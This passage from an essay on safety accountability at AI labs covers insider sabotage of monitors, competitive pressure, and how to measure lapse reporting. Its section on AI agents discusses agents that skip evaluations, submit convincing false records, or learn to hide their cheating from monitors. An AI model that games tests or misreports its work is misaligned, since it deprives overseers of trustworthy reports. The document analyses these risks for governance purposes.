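Strictness makes more sense for the company. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security remain liable even for harm caused by third parties. A company that must pay for an accident can add a second check or an automatic block, which A could not do alone. But its managers might then pressure engineers, which is another reason for a panel to examine deadlines.

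### Malicious insiders

An engineer who wanted to sabotage a lab's safety work could switch off a monitor, blame forgetfulness, and be thanked for reporting it. The scheme would not reduce penalties for sabotage, but a panel that saw only one well-disguised case would have no reason to suspect sabotage.

The safety team sees every report, so it is better placed to notice a pattern. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 is malicious and fakes three lapses a year, while an honest engineer has a 5% chance of forgetting an evaluation each year. After one lapse, the chance that the engineer is malicious is about 2%. Three lapses would raise it to nearly 90% if honest lapses were independent, but overworked people forget repeatedly. If 2% of honest staff are so overloaded that they have an even chance of forgetting three times, the chance of malice after three lapses is about 9%. A 9% chance justifies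 a discreet security inquiry but not an accusation.

The lab can suspend someone's access during such an inquiry without calling it a punishment. It should send a case straight to security staff if someone tampered with logs or if the lapse helped an outsider. Disciplining engineers according to outcomes would be no better at finding saboteurs, since a careful saboteur will avoid visible harm until it is too late to respond.

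### Competitive pressure and safety culture

The manager who allowed two days may have been following orders from an executive who feared that a competitor would release first. The panel can trace the decision upwards, but its members work for the lab or depend on it for their fees, so they are unlikely to discipline the chief executive. Cases about executives should therefore go to the board.

Even a determined board may give way to commercial pressure. Kroll and colleagues argue that good safety practices fail when the market rewards speed, and that outside constraints such as regulation are needed where safety conflicts with a company's interests. Courts can supply some of that constraint. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost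 little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. Similarly, a court might not excuse a lab for skipping an evaluation just because its competitors skip it too.

A deeper objection is that no procedure can create a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and paperwork that nobody uses to make decisions can become an expensive ritual. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which appointing an official critic did little good when the dissent was insincere.

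This objection is largely right, as shown by the hospitals that adopted just culture only on paper. But a lab can change how it treats people before it changes what they believe. Engineers learn that approval matters when they see a release delayed because an approver refused an exception, and no training session could teach them that. If refusals never delay a release, staff will correctly conclude that the form doesn't matter.

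### When an AI agent skips the test

AI agents now write and run much of a lab's code, so the "engineer" that leaves out an evaluation may be one of them. A lab can't withhold an agent's bonus, and coaching it means changing its instructions, permissions or training. Training can backfire if it penalises only the cheating a monitor detects. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) found in a mathematical model that this can favour agents that hide their cheating, while rewarding honest reports of unsolvable tasks can help.

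Someone must still answer for the missing test. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations with good safety records spread safety duties widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly. A lab can do this by naming one owner for each required evaluation before any agent starts work. The consequences for that owner depend on what they did and knew.

| What the owner did | Likely finding |
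|---|---|
| Told the agent to skip the evaluation | The same as if the owner had skipped it |
| Told the agent only to finish by Friday, knowing that agents cut corners | At-risk behaviour, or reckless after a specific warning |
| Told the agent to run the evaluation, made the required checks and received a convincing false record | No lapse by the owner; the lab must fix the agent and the checks |
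| Approved the agent's record without making the required checks | Human error or at-risk behaviour, depending on why |

The substitution test is unusually easy to apply to an agent, because the lab can give the same model the same task 100 times and count how often it skips the evaluation. If it skips the evaluation in 30 runs, anyone who had tried the task a few times would probably have seen the problem, and somebody should have tried it. If it skips the evaluation only once, the owner had little chance of foreseeing the lapse.

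Naming an owner can also produce a scapegoat. Approving 200 agent runs a day at three minutes each takes ten hours. If an owner with that workload misses a skipped test, the panel should look first at the manager who assigned the work. An owner who finds and reports an agent's lapse should be treated as A would be, since the lab depends on such reports even more when no person performed the work.

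### Measuring whether the scheme works

The best single measure is the share of lapses found by random audits that someone had already reported. Unlike a count of reports, this share rises only if people report a larger proportion of the lapses that auditors find. Only reports made before the auditors chose their sample should count.

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), similarly checked whether hospitals' systems contained cases of harm that the inspector general's own reviewers had found. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were missing and another 16% were unclear, so the hospitals had captured between 35% and 51%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not thought that the event counted as harm. Engineers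 could make the same mistake about a skipped test, so the lab's definition of a lapse should not mention harm.

According to TechTarget, the inspectors' earlier audit, in 2012, had found 86% of events missing, which shows that such a measure can be tracked over time. But hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements. A lab needs several measures to avoid the same result.

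| Measure | Sign of success | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Audited lapses that somebody had already reported | A larger share | The share swings widely when there are few lapses |
| Lapses per 100 audited evaluations | Fewer | Engineers may run token tests |
| Time between a skipped evaluation and the missing test | Shorter | It leaves out lapses nobody finds |
| Refused exceptions that delayed a release | Nearly all | Approvers may refuse only when a delay is convenient |
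| Penalties for similar conduct with and without harm | No difference | Harmful cases may be too rare to compare |
| Staff who say they would report their own lapse | A larger share | People may not do what they say |

If auditors find 20 lapses and staff had already reported 8 of them, the reported share is 40%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Managers should not draw strong conclusions from one quarter's figure. Their bonuses should not depend on these figures either, because the missile officers' scores stopped being a good measure of what crews could do once promotion depended on them.

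A lab could learn more by starting the scheme in a randomly chosen half of its teams before the rest. If the scheme raised the share of lapses that staff report from 20% to 50%, auditors would need to find about 40 lapses in each half to have a good chance of detecting the change, and more if teams differed greatly. If they found 20 lapses a year in each half, that would take at least two years.
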